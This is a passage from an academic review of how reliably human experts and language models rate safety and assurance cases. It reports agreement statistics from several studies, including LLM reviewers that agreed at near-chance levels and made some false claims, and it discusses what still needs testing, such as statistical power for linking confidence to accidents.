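When the experts rated why the flaws in the cruise control case mattered, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 percent, compared with the 57 percent expected by chance.

Only two experts took part, and they rated the quality of objections rather than the strength of an argument. Their disagreement is still a warning for any method that depends on a search for defeaters, because reviewers have to decide which objections are specific and reasonable enough to pursue. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the rating, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Such software can give the same defeater the same rating every time, but because it was trained on undisputed ratings, its ratings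 cannot show which expert was right about the other defeaters.

Assessors did better on a related task in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). Two people scored security controls from 0 to 3, using written criteria and a list of acceptable evidence. Their scores matched in 18 of 30 instances and were within one level in 29. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalized larger differences. Most disagreements arose when documents described a control but the assessors had no separate evidence they could inspect to confirm it.

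Clear criteria and definite evidence probably help, although the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much. Even a one-level disagreement can matter in a safety assessment. If the threshold for accepting evidence lies between 2 and 3, an assessor who rates the evidence 2 and one who rates it 3 reach opposite verdicts.

Reviewers can also reach agreement by talking. When Diemert and colleagues analyzed their interviews, two analysts independently labeled each passage by topic. They agreed on an average of 57 percent of the detailed labels before discussing them and 97 percent afterwards. Discussion may correct mistakes, but one person may also defer to the other. A trial of the first test would therefore need to record the assessors' verdicts before they meet.

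### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have also used language models to find objections and to review whole cases. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports early results on two systems, for which language models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. A model that makes some poor suggestions may still be worth using if it finds an objection that people missed.

Rating a case proved harder. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four assurance cases against each of four criteria, such as whether the argument was clear and whether it could withstand objections. They tried three ways of giving instructions and ran each combination five times, collecting 960 reviews. Each review included a rating from 1 (no errors) to 5 (completely flawed).

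The models' average ratings were fairly similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75. But a version of kappa for several raters ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so the models agreed about as often as chance would predict. Averages can hide this. If one model rates two cases 2 and 4 while another rates them 4 and 2, both average 3 although they disagree about each case. (This version of kappa gives no credit for near misses, so ratings of 2 and 3 count as complete disagreement.)

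The reviews identified some real gaps. DeepSeek-R1, for example, identified that a drug pump's safety case gave no evidence for its claim that the developers had dealt with the danger of overdose. All four models also made some false statements, including references to parts of an argument that did not exist.

One of the researchers rated how informative the reviews were, again with 1 as the best score. Detailed step-by-step instructions improved the average scores from 2.65–3.65 to 1.1–2.05. Yet agreement between the models' ratings stayed close to chance, so an informative review did not mean the rating was repeatable. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the reviews. The models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

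### What remains to be tested

The three tests have received very uneven attention:

| Test | Calculated confidence | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Different assessors get similar results | Tried in part: students repeated their own assessments, and one language model repeated its estimates | Tried in part: two experts rated defeaters, not whole arguments |
| Acceptable rewordings change little | Tried on paper: three techniques gave substantially different results when hazards were merged or divided | Not tried in these studies |
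| More confidence goes with fewer accidents | Not tried in these studies | Not tried in these studies |

The second test would be fairly easy to try on human judgement. Researchers could give half the assessors the argument with 21 hazards and the other half the version that describes 19 of them as one hazard. If the two halves accepted the argument at very different rates, human judgement would have the same fault as the formulas.

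The third test is much harder because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Suppose serious accidents happen to 1 percent of systems rated high-confidence and 3 percent of those rated lower. With 50 systems in each group, researchers would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no accidents in either group. They would need about 760 systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

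Regulators also distort the record by sending weak cases back. The systems that earned the least confidence then never enter service, or do so only after their developers have improved them. Confidence might then seem unrelated to accidents even if the original assessments were accurate.

Researchers could plant known flaws in realistic arguments, such as a proof that starts from the wrong premises. Some assessors would only read the arguments, and others would also calculate confidence. The researchers could then count how many flaws each group found and how often it rejected an argument with no flaws. This would show whether calculating confidence helps people distinguish good arguments from bad ones, but not whether confidence predicts accidents.
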